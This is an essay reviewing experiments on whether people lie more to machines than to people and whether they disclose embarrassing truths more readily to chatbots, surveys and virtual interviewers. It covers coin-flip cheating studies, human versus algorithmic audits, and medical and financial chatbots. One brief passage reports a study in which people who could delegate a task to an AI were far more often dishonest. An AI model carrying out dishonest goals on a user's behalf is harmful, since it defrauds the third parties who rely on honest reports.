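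Calling a person differs from filling in a form in two ways, because the call has a live listener and uses speech instead of typing. In a text chat, students who typed to a person cheated less than students who typed into a form (p = 0.033) and about as much as students who spoke to a person (p = 0.49). Students who interacted with a recorded voice, which involved speech but no listener, cheated more than those who spoke to a live experimenter (p = 0.025) and about as much as those who used the form. The presence of a live person therefore reduced cheating, while speech had little or no effect.

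This result fits poorly with the "computers are social actors" theory, which predicts that a human voice triggers some social restraint whoever or whatever produces it. But the recording only prompted students for their results and could not react to them, and the ranges in the table are wide enough that the voice could have lowered the cheating rate by ten percentage points or more. Cohn and his co-authors showed that a recorded voice deters cheating much less than a person does, but not that it has no effect.

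The experimenters knew every student's name and email address and needed the reports to pay them. Students who reported to a machine could therefore expect a person to connect the number of wins they claimed with them later, but they still lied more than students who reported to a person on a call. At least in this experiment, a person who would learn of the lie afterwards restrained people much less than one who was present when they told it.

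### A model of lying in front of others

Why would a listener matter if nobody can prove anything? Several economists, including Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) and Khalmetski and Sliwka (2019), had already built models to explain why people who are safe from punishment do not take all the money they could. Much of their reasoning fits into a simplified formula. Suppose a student won w tosses and reports n. The report is worth this much to her:

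U(n) = 2n − C(n, w) − θ · s(n)

The first term, 2n, is her payment in francs. C is the private discomfort she would feel about lying even if nobody heard the report, and it is zero when she tells the truth. Suspicion, s(n), is the probability an observer would assign to a report of n being a lie. The weight θ is her social image concern, meaning how much she minds that suspicion.

Reports of more wins are more suspicious because high totals are less likely to happen by chance. About 32% of people who toss a coin ten times win six or seven tosses, but only 5.5% win eight or more, and about one in a thousand wins all ten.

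Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student won five tosses and that guilt makes any lie worth 2 francs less to her. Suspicion is zero for a report of five, 0.1 for seven and 0.9 for ten, and θ is the weight she gives it. Telling the truth earns her 10 francs. Reporting seven is worth 14 − 2 − 0.1θ, and reporting ten is worth 20 − 2 − 0.9θ. If θ is 10 when she reports to a person, seven is worth 11 and ten is worth 9, so she reports seven. If θ is 2 when she reports to a machine, seven is worth 11.8 and ten is worth 16.2, so she reports ten. The model therefore predicts that people will tell smaller, more believable lies to a person than to a machine.

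The students' reports fit this well. Of the 238 who reported to a person, by voice or text, 20 claimed eight or more wins (8.4%). Of the 230 who reported to a machine, 48 did (20.9%). Luck would produce about 13 such reports in each group, which leaves roughly 7 suspicious reports to people and 35 to machines. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and field of study, the share of students claiming eight or more wins was about three times as large with a machine. About 42% of students reported six or seven wins, compared with the 32% expected from honest tossing, but these reports were equally common with people and with machines.

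Lying to a person may also feel worse than lying to a machine, even if the person suspects nothing, in which case C changes along with θ. If C also grows with the size of the lie, the formula would produce the same pattern, with large lies rarer to a person than to a machine. The coin-toss results cannot rule out this explanation.

To measure image concern directly, Cohn and colleagues asked 156 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, to imagine taking part in the experiment. These people expected to care less about the experimenter's opinion when reporting to the recorded voice than when calling a person, by about 1.5 standard deviations. They also overestimated the effect on behaviour. They guessed that students would report 7.3 wins to the recording and 5.9 to a person, but the real averages were 6.0 and 5.4. People who compare two imagined situations seem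 to predict the direction of an observer's effect correctly but exaggerate its size, so the 1.5 figure is probably too high.

Fear of getting caught is a less likely explanation. Nobody could prove a lie, and students who described themselves as cautious about risk cheated about as much as the others and responded no more strongly to the presence of a person. A student on a call may still have worried that the experimenter would cough or pause at the ninth win, but that worry is about suspicion and belongs in the model. Students also felt equally little time pressure with people and with machines.

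The model also implies that people would tell a machine fewer lies meant to win a good opinion or spare someone's feelings, such as claiming to have read a book or to love a present they dislike. People have little reason to tell these lies if the listener has no opinions or feelings.

### Liars choose the machine

People often choose whether to deal with a person or a machine. In their second experiment, Cohn and his co-authors had 380 new students toss a coin ten times and report the results on the online form. The students then tossed ten more times and chose whether to report those results by calling the experimenter or using the form again.

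They split almost evenly, with 50.5% choosing the call. But students who had claimed more wins in the first round chose the form more often, by 5.9 percentage points for each win above five. The real link between lying and preferring a machine is probably stronger, because some students with high scores were honest and lucky, and had no reason to avoid the experimenter. Shyness is not an obvious explanation, since students knew when they chose that the second round would begin with a short Skype call either way.

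Only a quarter of the students were invited to the second round, and 88 took part. Those who had chosen the form reported winning 65.9% of the time and those who had chosen the call 59.7%, which correspond to cheating rates of about 32% and 19%. The difference was not quite significant, but became significant after adjusting for students' backgrounds.

The researchers suggest that a company could look harder at customers who choose to avoid its staff. Half of the students chose the form, so this would put many honest customers under suspicion. The result also shows why comparing insurance claims made to a chatbot with claims made by phone can mislead. The chatbot's claims could contain more lies because people lie more to a chatbot, because liars pick the chatbot, or both. Only random assignment, as in the first experiment, can separate these explanations.

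### Experiments that found no difference

Abeler, Becker and Falk (2014) and Conrads and Lotz (2015) also compared lying by telephone with lying on a computer, and neither found a significant difference. Cohn and colleagues object that these studies changed two things at once, removing the person and switching from voice to text. They are right, but their own comparison of a call with a form, which produced the threefold gap, changed both too. The switch to text could have hidden the effect of removing the person only if it made people more honest by about as much as removing the person made them less honest. There was no sign of this in Cohn and colleagues' text chat, where students were, if anything, slightly less honest than on the phone.

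A low level of lying better explains at least one of these results. *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* (Protte and Djawadi, 2025) reports that Abeler's team observed almost no cheating, and an observer cannot deter lies that people were not going to tell. This makes the null result weaker evidence against Cohn's account, but it also limits the account. The effect of a live listener may be large among students who are willing to cheat and close to zero in more honest groups.

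*Further from the Truth* (2020) ran a version of the coin-flip task in a laboratory, then online with people from the same pool whom the researchers could identify, and then with anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk. The identifiable online participants did not cheat more for money than those in the laboratory, though more of them probably never tossed the coin. The anonymous workers did cheat more for money. This suggests that physical distance from the researchers matters less than whether they know who the participants are. It doesn't contradict the Zurich results, where the experimenters knew everyone's name and the difference was whether a person took the report. Workers on Mechanical Turk differ from students in many ways besides anonymity, so the study can't show that anonymity alone caused the extra cheating.

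Pictures of eyes are the weakest substitute for a listener. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2015) reported that an image of watching eyes had no effect on dishonest behaviour, and eyes made no reliable difference in the pooled experiments on cheating either.

### Machines that watch

In the Zurich study, the machine only received the lie and gave no sign of detecting anything. Other researchers have used machines to monitor people, with different results.

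Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues (2015) found that a robot monitor with human-like features reduced cheating about as much as a human monitor did. Petisca and colleagues (2022) also used a robot, and Mol and colleagues (2020) used a digital avatar. According to Protte and Djawadi, both studies show that people cheat less in front of such a figure than when alone if it signals that it is aware of the situation, even if it cannot intervene.

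Signs of awareness may explain why the robots restrained people and the recorded voice did not. A recording that asks for the next result in the same tone after nine wins as after two does not seem to notice anything. Another possible explanation is that the robots were in the room. Even a robot that can't intervene could have a camera, and people may have suspected that it would pass on what it saw, in which case they were worried about the researchers rather than the robot.

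This matters because fear of detection, unlike fear of judgment, does not require an observer with opinions. A machine can deter people simply by being good at finding lies. The formula needs one more term for this, the expected penalty:

U(n) = 2n − C(n, w) − θ · s(n) − d(n) · F

Here d(n) is the chance that a check exposes the lie, and F is what the liar loses if exposed. Cohn and his co-authors set d to zero for everyone. Tax offices, insurers and employers can catch lies, and they increasingly use software to check for them.

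### Human and algorithmic auditors

Protte and Djawadi tested what happens when d is above zero. In December 2023, at Paderborn University in Germany, 170 students each drew a card from an urn and privately reported its number. At the end of each session, one randomly chosen student won €15 times the number they had reported, and the others received €7.50. The students knew that the cards ran from 1 to 6, but not that 95 of the 100 cards were twos. The researchers could therefore tell who had lied, which is not possible with the coin-flip task.

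The winner then faced an audit with two draws. The first determined whether the auditor would check the winner's card. The chance of a check was the reported number divided by ten, so a report of six led to a check 60% of the time. If the card did not match the report, a second draw determined whether the lie was penalised, and a bigger exaggeration made a penalty more likely. A penalised winner received only €7.50 times the true number. Across both draws, exaggerating by one number carried a 10% risk of a penalty, by two numbers 20%, and so on.

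A student who drew a two earned €30 by reporting it truthfully. Reporting a three earned €42 on average, a four €51, a five €57 and a six €60. Someone who cared only about average winnings would therefore report a six. But reporting a six instead of a five adds only €3 on average and raises the risk of a penalty from 30% to 40%, so a slightly cautious liar would report a four or five.

In half the conditions, an experimenter did the audit by drawing numbered balls from urns. In the other half, a computer program did it with the same odds, and an on-screen animation made it appear to be processing data. Within each half, some students knew the rules of the audit and others knew only that a human or a machine would decide whether to check the card and whether to reduce the prize.

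| | Human, known rules | Machine, known rules | Human, hidden rules | Machine, hidden rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 48 | 41 | 43 | 38 |
| Honest | 52.1% | 51.2% | 60.5% | 42.1% |
| Lied, but claimed less than six | 35.4% | 39.0% | 18.6% | 10.5% |
| Claimed six | 12.5% | 9.7% | 20.9% | 47.4% |
| Average exaggeration among liars | 2.26 | 2.40 | 3.06 | 3.73 |

When students knew the rules the auditor would apply, about half lied whether the auditor was a human or a machine, and they exaggerated by about the same amount (p = 0.64). When the rules were hidden, liars exaggerated more to a machine than to a human (p = 0.044). Nearly half of all students who faced the machine under hidden rules claimed a six, compared with about a fifth of those who faced a human. The share of students who lied at all ranged from 40% to 58% across conditions, but these differences could be due to chance.

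Protte and Djawadi think that when people know the rules, they treat the report as a gamble, weighing the odds and hardly considering the auditor's opinion. That may be right, but their design gave that opinion little chance to matter. Every student reported on a computer in a private cubicle, with no live listener in either condition. With about 17 people in a session and one winner, a student had roughly a 6% chance of ever facing the auditor. Even when the auditor was a machine, the experimenter looked at the winner's card in person, so a student who feared the experimenter's opinion had some reason to fear it in every condition.

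The result for hidden rules is harder to interpret. Protte and Djawadi suggest that without known odds, lying to a person feels morally questionable while lying to a machine feels more like gambling. Another possible explanation is that students had to guess d, and their guesses probably differed for humans and machines. They overwhelmingly rated humans as more prone to error, which alone would predict the opposite result, because people should take bigger risks with an auditor they expect to miss things. But they also thought humans had more discretion. A human might single out anyone who claims a six, while an unknown algorithm might check people at random.

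The comparison of exaggeration under hidden rules also rests on small samples, with 17 liars who faced a human and 22 who faced a machine, and each of those conditions ran in only two sessions. Hiding the machine's rules had a much larger effect (d = 1.5, p < 0.0001), and Protte and Djawadi advise more confidence in that result. An organisation that audits people with software may therefore invite larger lies by keeping its methods secret, though secrecy did not reliably increase the number of people who lied.

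### Judgment without detection in shops

Espartel, Rohden and Araújo, in *No one is watching*, tried to measure judgment and detection separately in encounters between customers and companies. In their main studies, people imagined buying a £1,000 computer with a 10% discount voucher. The system mistakenly takes off 30%, and the customer must decide whether to mention it or keep the extra £200. Some people read that they were dealing with a human employee called Alex, and others with an AI agent.

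In a study of 128 people, the intention to keep the money averaged 5.41 out of 7 with the AI and 4.74 with Alex. People also felt less judged by the AI, as measured by statements such as one about being anxious that the agent might form a bad impression of them. Those who felt less judged were more willing to keep the money, and once the researchers controlled for how judged people felt, whether the agent was an AI or a human no longer had a clear effect. In a further study of 241 people, half read that the company would never find out and half that it audited discounts often. The gap between AI and human was about the same either way (p = 0.95), which suggests that feeling less judged by the AI mattered separately from the risk of detection.

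The paper's more elaborate conclusion is that feeling unjudged leads to misconduct mainly in people who do not think of themselves as especially moral and who expect to escape detection. The evidence for this is weak, with a confidence interval running from −0.58 to −0.01. Some of the figures also look wrong. In the larger study, the standard deviations reported for intentions are too large to be possible on the seven-point scale described, given how high the means are. The basic differences between AI and human in the two studies and a pilot all have p-values between 0.03 and 0.05, just under the usual cutoff for significance. Participants could not gain any money by misbehaving.

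Before people read about the computer, Espartel and his co-authors also had some of them write about a time when they had worried that someone was judging them. This did not make them feel more judged by the AI. The researchers conclude that people hold back when they believe the agent in front of them can judge, and that a general reminder of being judged does not substitute for that belief.

Other researchers in this field would attribute the difference to conscience. Espartel and his co-authors list eight earlier studies of machines and consumer misconduct, and in four of them the researchers explain their results at least partly by anticipated guilt, which is weaker when people deal with a machine. In the formula, weaker guilt is a lower C, whereas Espartel's explanation is a lower θ. The two explanations are hard to separate with questionnaires, because someone who expects to feel guilty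 towards Alex probably also expects Alex to think badly of them.

### Chatbots and current assistants

Very few experiments have paid people to lie to a chatbot, and fewer still to an assistant like those in use in 2026. The closest is Biener and Waeber's *Would I lie to you?* (2024), in which participants reported the outcome of a private random draw, which decided their pay, to either a chatbot or a human. The researchers also varied how strongly the counterpart signalled agency. Signs of agency made people more honest with the human but not with the chatbot. When these signs were present, people were more honest with the human than with the chatbot.

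In Biener and Waeber's study, participants who used an ordinary online form were as honest as those who chatted with a human. This conflicts with the Zurich results, in which the form drew about twice as much cheating as text chat with a person. If Biener and Waeber's result holds, the absence of a human cannot fully explain why people lied more to the chatbot, because the form lacks a human too. Something about the chatbot may have made lying easier. People may associate a form with official paperwork and an institution that keeps records, while a chatbot may seem more like a game. This explanation is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

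The agency result also seems to conflict with the robot studies, in which signals of awareness did make people more honest. But Biener and Waeber's chatbot received the report, while the robots monitored people. People may more readily believe that a robot is there to catch them than that a chatbot minds a lie. In tax reporting, where software also records what people declare, LaMothe and Bobek (2020) found that people were more willing to misreport to a program than to a human professional, and attributed this to a weaker sense that somebody was there.

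Lying to an assistant also differs from having one lie for you, which Köbis and colleagues (2025) studied. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that 95% of people in their experiments were honest when they did the task themselves, but only 12–16% were when they could set an AI a general goal.

The most relevant experiment with a current model tested giving rather than lying. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Beforehand, some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and the rest had no discussion. The researchers promised that there was no deception and that they would carry out the winner's decision.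 Neither conversation changed how much people chose to give. This comes close to the missing design for generosity, in which a human benefits while a machine observes, except that the machine also gave advice.

The human adviser didn't change behaviour either, so the result cannot show that ChatGPT was less of an observer than a person. The study began with about 150 people per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.32 standard deviations. Real observers raise generosity by about 0.28 on average, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that size.

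Repeating the coin-flip task with a current assistant would be cheap, and the Zurich design already supplies the controls. Unlike the recorded voice, an assistant that can remark on a run of nine wins would show that it had noticed, which seemed to matter with the robots. This might lower the cheating rate towards the 8% seen in the phone calls, or the rate might stay near the 20% seen with the recording if people assume that the assistant makes the remark without forming an opinion.

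## Telling a machine embarrassing truths

Students in the Zurich coin-flip study lied more when no live person took their report. If they did so because nobody was there to suspect them, people should also find it easier to admit embarrassing things when nobody is there. The woman with the card debt gains little by lying to an adviser, but she may leave out her spending on clothes and restaurants. She might leave out less with a machine. Researchers measure this kind of candor in three ways that are easy to confuse.

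Stated willingness is what people say they would tell, as when an experimenter asks a woman how comfortable she would be explaining her debt to a chatbot. Amount disclosed is what she does tell, which researchers measure by counting words or embarrassing answers, or by rating how intimate her account is. Accuracy is how well her account matches the facts, and checking it takes a record, such as her card statements. A person can expect to hold back and then tell everything, or write three pages that avoid the main point. Researchers in this field often call longer or more embarrassing answers "more honest", but they can show this only by checking accuracy.

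### Computer forms and automated interviewers

In 1996, Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler pooled the early experiments on computer questionnaires and found that people disclosed more personal information on a computer than by traditional methods. *It's Only a Computer*, by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, reports that the effect was strongest for illegal, unethical or stigmatised matters. Weisband and Kiesler attributed the greater disclosure to people feeling safe from criticism and having an illusion of privacy, as if their answers disappeared into the machine, even though researchers would read them.

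Survey researchers had already found a way to produce a similar effect on paper. The interviewer asks a question aloud, and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People admit more this way than when they answer aloud, even though they know somebody will open the envelope later. The Zurich students also minded a live listener more than someone reading their answers later.

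Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2015) separated the effect of typing from the effect of automation in *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*. They randomly assigned 634 iPhone owners to answer 32 survey questions from either a professional interviewer or an automated system, by voice or by text message. The automated voice was a recording of a woman reading the questions. For 15 of the questions, the researchers counted how often each person gave an answer that many people would rather not give, such as exercising less than one day a week, never attending religious services, or having a number of sexual partners in the top tenth of the sample.

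People gave more of these answers by text than by voice, and more to the automated system than to a person. The two effects were independent, so people also gave more of them to a recorded voice than to a live one. In the text interviews, 46% said they had smoked more than a hundred cigarettes in their lives, compared with 37% by voice, and 25% said they exercised less than once a week, compared with 13%. The effect of automation works out to about 0.22 standard deviations, which is small.

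The effect of automation also wasn't concentrated in the most shameful topics. Automation made a reliable difference to answers about drinking, religious attendance and reading newspapers, though few people are probably deeply ashamed of not reading a newspaper. The difference for smoking and sexual partners came from texting. With 15 questions and two comparisons for each, some of this pattern is probably chance, but it gives little support to the idea that automation increases candor most on the most shameful topics.

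Of the people invited, 43% finished the automated interviews and 60% finished the human ones. Schober and colleagues calculated that the 51 people who broke off an automated interview would have needed to disclose 98% less than the others to cancel the difference in disclosure, which is implausible. The calculation does not cover the larger number who never started. They could have been more guarded than those who took part, although the participants in all four groups were similar in age, education and income.

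Schober's team had no records to check, so they assumed that more embarrassing answers were more accurate. Earlier work by Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) supports this assumption. They compared recent university graduates' answers about their academic performance with the university's records. Graduates who filled in a web form admitted more failures and answered more accurately than those who spoke to a telephone interviewer, and those who answered a recorded voice fell in between. But the assumption only holds for behaviour that people tend to hide. Some respondents are embarrassed to report many sexual partners while others boast about it, and Schober and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know which norms their participants held.

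### Presence and belief

Gratch and colleagues distinguish two ways a human interviewer might inhibit people. "Mere presence" is the physical company of another person, and "mere belief" is the belief that another person is judging one's answers at that moment, whether or not anyone is. Mere belief is close to perceiving an observer, except that the observer must be human. Common ways of asking questions differ in which of the two they involve.

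| Way of asking | Person in the room | Belief that a person is judging now |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face interview | Yes | Yes |
| Interviewer with a sealed envelope | Yes | No |
| Call or text chat with an interviewer | No | Yes |
| Paper or computer form | No | No |
| Virtual interviewer, described as a program | No | No |
| Virtual interviewer, described as a person's puppet | No | Yes |

Gratch's team compared the two virtual interviewers in an experiment published in 2014. They recruited 239 adults through the classified-ads website Craigslist, and each spoke with an animated woman on a screen. She began with easy questions, such as where the person was from, and moved on to symptoms, such as trouble sleeping. She finished with cheerful questions, such as what the person was most proud of. She also nodded, smiled and offered sympathy.

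The experiment separately varied what participants believed about the figure and what actually controlled it. The researchers told some participants that the figure was an artificial intelligence, and others that it was a puppet through which a colleague in another room would see, hear and talk to them. In each group, a program ran some of the conversations and a hidden human operator ran the others. The operators chose from the same recorded questions and responses as the program, and were not supposed to know what the participants had been told. Nobody else was ever in the room, so physical presence could not explain differences between conditions.

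Afterwards participants answered questionnaires on how much they had feared the interviewer's judgment and on impression management. Those who believed they had talked to a program scored lower on fear (16.5 against 18.6) and on impression management (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a program or a person had actually run the conversation made no significant difference to either score. This makes sense if the fear is of judgment, because that fear depends on whether participants believe a person is there, even if they are wrong. A real operator could only have affected the scores by making the conversation better. Participants rated the human-run version as easier to use because the program made more mistakes, but the mistakes did not make them more afraid. One participant who had heard about the listener said "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there".

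However, the researchers discarded a large part of their sample. They left out 21 sessions in which the operator learned what the participant had been told. They also asked everyone at the end whether a computer or a human had controlled the figure, and dropped those whose answer did not match what they had been told. These exclusions left 154 people, which implies that about 64, more than a quarter of those recruited, had not believed what the researchers told them. The researchers then dropped another nine sessions because the program had failed.

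Random assignment makes groups comparable only if everyone stays in them. Suppose a man is told that a person is listening, but feels so little judged that he decides the figure is a program. He fails the check and is dropped, so his group loses one of its calmest members. A woman is told that the figure is a program, but feels so watched that she decides a person is there. She is dropped too, and her group loses one of its most anxious members. Each loss widens the gap in the direction the researchers predicted. Comparing everyone by what they were told, whether or not they believed it, would have avoided this problem.

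The gap was not large. The paper reports an effect size of 0.75 for fear, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.38. The result for impression management has a p-value of about 0.051, just above the usual cut-off, although the paper marks it as significant. Neither questionnaire measured disclosure, as Gratch and colleagues acknowledge. A journal version added observers' ratings of people's apparent willingness to disclose, and those who believed they were talking to a program scored about half a point higher on a scale from −3 to +3.

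*Virtual Assistants are Unlikely to Reduce Patient Non-Disclosure*, by Jorgenson, Ozkes and colleagues, also points out a problem with the comparison itself. Confiding in a stranger who watches from another room through a cartoon is awkward, probably more so than confiding in a doctor across a desk. The experiment therefore shows that a hidden human listener makes people somewhat more guarded, not that they would tell a program more than they would tell a doctor. It also didn't include an ordinary computer form, so it cannot show that the smiles and nods added anything. The benefit may not last either. Gratch and colleagues cite work by Laura Vardoulakis in which people who talked repeatedly to a virtual figure described themselves in increasingly flattering terms, while users of a text system became less flattering about themselves over time.

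### What people expect to tell a medical chatbot

Patients often hide things from doctors for fear of judgment. Jorgenson's team argued that if people told a virtual assistant more, hospitals might have a moral duty to use one. To test whether people would tell it more, the team asked participants to imagine having their health history taken.

In one survey, 77 students said whether they would prefer a doctor or an assistant to collect each part of their medical history. They preferred the doctor for everything except social history, which included sexual behaviour and drug use. For that part, the average was close to neutral, but most individuals strongly preferred one or the other. Almost all of the students also rated their comfort with disclosing above 4 out of 5, so they had little embarrassment for an assistant to reduce.

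Another survey asked 144 students how truthfully they would answer a doctor and an AI assistant. They expected to be slightly less truthful with the assistant, by about a quarter of a point. On sexual and reproductive health, they expected to be half a point more truthful with the assistant, but that difference could have been chance (p = 0.12). Jorgenson and colleagues concluded that assistants are unlikely to get patients to withhold less. They suggest this is because patients who expect the doctor to read their answers are still telling the doctor.

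Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, studied a more shameful subject. They showed 373 people a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" and asked how likely they would be to disclose private information. The words were the same for everyone, but some imagined a doctor in person, some saw a text chat with a doctor, and some saw a text chat with a bot.

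Willingness was highest with the doctor in person (4.78), then the doctor by text (4.23), then the chatbot (3.85). People also felt no less constrained with the chatbot, which contradicts the idea that they speak more freely to a machine because it cannot judge them. The difference between the doctor by text and the chatbot was not significant, and many participants may not have realized that the doctor's text chat was with a person. On a seven-point scale of agreement that they had chatted with a machine, those who saw the doctor's text chat averaged 5.12, compared with 5.92 for the chatbot. The clear result is that people would rather talk to a doctor in person than type to what they take for a machine.

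Both studies measured only stated willingness in an imagined situation. People are poor judges of their own reactions to machines, as the workers who overestimated cheating in the Zurich study showed. Their expectations may still matter a good deal, because someone who expects to be guarded with a medical chatbot may never start a conversation with it.

### What people tell chatbots and AI interviewers

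Many people who use chatbots for personal matters report telling them secrets. In a survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes, Imagining the Digital Future found that 39% had told it things they would not tell other people. Although only 31% had a lot of trust or complete trust that their chats were private, 73% agreed that they were open and honest with AI. Verasight's *A third have told an AI something*, a survey of 353 Americans in September 2025, found that 32% had, in the previous month, told an AI a secret they had kept from friends and family.

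In the companion survey, 17% said they often or sometimes felt judged after a conversation with AI. This is a direct sign that some users experience the assistant as an observer, even in a group that had chosen to confide in it. The figures probably miss some secrets too. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center invited people to describe what they told AI but not other people, one declined "because people are going to read this", and another asked why they would tell the survey what they did not tell anyone else. Both withheld their answers at the thought of later readers, even though they were filling in a form with no interviewer present.

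Experiments with real conversations show smaller differences than these surveys might suggest. In Croes and colleagues' *Digital Confessions* (2024), 286 people disclosed something to a human or a chatbot, which was either more or less empathetic. They rated their disclosures as equally intimate with either partner. They feared judgment less with the chatbot but trusted the human more. Only feeling anonymous directly predicted how intimate the disclosures were. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' pooled result that people were about as candid with machines as with humans.

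People may fear a machine less but trust a person more, and these effects could cancel out. The lack of a difference therefore need not mean that people treat machines and humans the same way, as the "computers are social actors" theory holds.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with a trained person or with an AI, and told them which they had. The questions were about getting help with their studies, including a time they had needed help and not asked for it. The AI interviews drew about 65% more text from each student in a similar amount of time, but the AI also asked more than twice as many questions, so the extra text is weak evidence of greater candor. Individual answers tended to be longer with the human interviewers, though this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the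 number of tests.

Two people who rated the answers without knowing who had asked the questions found them equally specific, but the study had so few students that it could have missed a difference of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Students skipped questions 22 times, always with the AI. Skipping a person's question seems rude, so feeling less social obligation can also lead people to disclose less. The AI was a small model that ran on the researchers' own computers, and a current assistant would probably ask better follow-up questions.

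People often claim that AI interviews are especially candid, but few studies can support this. *MimiTalk* (Liu and Yu, 2025) reports that ten researchers interviewed by both an AI and a human gave the AI more candid answers about academic integrity. Its larger comparison was between 121 AI interviews and 1,271 media interviews, in which people speak to the public as well as to the interviewer. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), 571 people discussed migration with an AI. Those who finished liked it at least as well as a standard survey, but the study had no human interviewers for comparison. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) recommends AI voice interviewers for sensitive topics such as money and sexuality, mostly by extending the older findings on forms and recordings.

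Another limit is whether people will talk to an AI at all. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025), an AI called 104 members of a survey panel. Of the 70 who picked up, 29 hung up during the introduction, which said that the caller was an AI. Most of those who later answered a human interviewer's questions about the call said they were at least as comfortable with an AI as with a human interviewer, but this group did not include the people who had hung up during the introduction.

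### Shame against competence

So, Sussman and Yang offer an explanation for these mixed results in the study of embarrassing problems that Vereckey describes. People generally think a human adviser is more competent than an AI and also more likely to judge them, and they weigh one against the other. In simplified form, someone prefers the AI when

J<sub>human</sub> − J<sub>AI</sub> > K<sub>human</sub> − K<sub>AI</sub>

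Here J is how much judgment the person expects from each adviser, and K is how competent each seems, on the same scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman rates a human adviser's competence at 8 and an AI's at 6. If medical bills caused her debt, she might expect judgment of 1 from the human and 0 from the AI. That difference of 1 is less than the competence gap of 2, so she goes to the human. If she spent the money on clothes, she might expect judgment of 4 from the human and 1 from the AI. That difference of 3 is more than 2, so she goes to the AI. If she rated the AI's competence at 8 too, she would choose it even when medical bills caused the debt.

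So and his co-authors tested both sides of the inequality with 744 people. They varied the advisers' skill and how embarrassing the problem was, with the worst cases including being caught exaggerating one's professional qualifications. According to Vereckey, each factor made people more likely to choose the AI, and either could be decisive if it was strong enough. The gap between competence and judgment was also a better predictor of whether people would disclose a problem than either factor alone. People can therefore prefer an AI that seems mediocre if the problem is embarrassing enough, or one that seems excellent even if the problem isn't embarrassing.

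The inequality also explains why automated surveys have a more reliable advantage than medical chatbots. A survey gives no advice, so people have no reason to care how competent the interviewer is, and any difference in expected judgment favours the machine. Patients, however, disclose things to get help. Alsaad and colleagues' participants may have preferred to tell a doctor about hearing voices, despite the stigma, because a doctor can help. But they did not expect to feel less constrained with the chatbot, which the inequality does not explain.

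It can also explain too much, because researchers can attribute any finding of no difference to shame and competence cancelling out, unless they measured both. Although So and his co-authors did measure both, the outcome in the experiment with 744 people was which adviser people chose, not what they went on to say. Testing the explanation for candor would require randomly assigning people to a human or an AI, separately varying how shameful the problem is and how competent the adviser seems, and then counting what people disclose.

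People can also have reasons other than fear of judgment to confide in a chatbot instead of a person. One respondent to the companion survey, who has bipolar disorder, tells a chatbot how severe the illness gets but does not tell family, who would worry, or a therapist, who might insist on a hospital stay. The respondent does not mention being judged, and values the chatbot because it will not be upset and cannot make anyone do anything. An assistant that could alert a doctor would lose this advantage, however kind it was. In another of Jorgenson's surveys, 300 Americans read about a nurse or a virtual assistant who sought outside help for a patient, for instance because he seemed suicidal. They rated the same action about one point less ethical on a seven-point scale when the assistant took it.

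### Fewer excuses

In the third experiment by So and his co-authors, people described a real embarrassing problem, and twice as many justified themselves to a human as to an AI. People can justify themselves and still make the same admission, so this difference doesn't show that they were more candid with the AI. Someone could tell a human adviser "I spent it on clothes, but I'd had an awful year" and tell an AI "I spent it on clothes". Both statements admit the same thing and differ only in impression management.

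She may even have told the AI less. If the awful year was a divorce that also halved her household income, it is a private truth that an adviser needs to know. People who feel no need to explain themselves to a machine may leave out this kind of background along with excuses meant to make them look good, and may get worse advice as a result.

The two reviewers in the experiment scored how directly people admitted the cause of the embarrassment, how much detail they gave, and whether they justified it. The missing excuses would be part of a real gain in candor if people were also more direct and more detailed with the AI, but they would be lost information if people were equally direct and gave less detail. Vereckey reports figures only for the justifications, so which of these happened is unclear. Gratch's experiment leaves the same question open, because it found slightly less impression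 management but did not measure how much people disclosed.

Even a higher score for detail would need a check on accuracy. The extra pay for disclosing more gave people a reason to embellish, and nobody could compare their stories with a bank statement or a computer's history. If people embellish more for a machine, as the Zurich results suggest, they will invent some of what they tell it for pay, and the amount they disclose will overstate their candor.

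Most users of an assistant are not paid to confess, and they have a reason to be accurate, because wrong facts lead to bad advice. The woman may therefore be more truthful with an assistant than an experiment would suggest. Zaino, in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, quotes So's paper as saying that fear of being judged by a knowledgeable person can stop people from disclosing what that person needs to know to give useful advice. A simple test would be to ask people with debts to explain them to a human or an AI adviser and then, with their permission, to compare what they said with their card statements.

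## What human-like names, faces and voices change

The woman with the card debt may tell an assistant more than she would tell a human adviser because she does not expect it to think badly of her. But companies often give assistants human-like cues, such as names, faces, voices, small talk and expressed feelings. If these cues make the assistant seem enough like a person, she may start to feel judged. She may also feel more at ease, and people usually tell more to someone they feel at ease with. Researchers have found some evidence for both effects.

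### Politeness to computers

In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), people did a task with a computer, then rated its performance on that computer, on a different one or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave it kinder ratings. The effects were very large, with sizes between 1.07 and 2.06. But each group had only ten people, and groups that small usually produce a significant result only when chance exaggerates the effect. Heyselaar's failed replication was of an earlier version of this experiment.

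Those computers had no face. Lee Sproull and colleagues (1996) found that people described themselves more favourably to a talking face on a screen than to plain text, and felt less relaxed with the face. Kang and Morie (2013) describe a later experiment by Krämer and colleagues, in which people choosing between an educational documentary and an entertaining programme gave more respectable answers when an animated figure asked than when the question came as text or sound alone.

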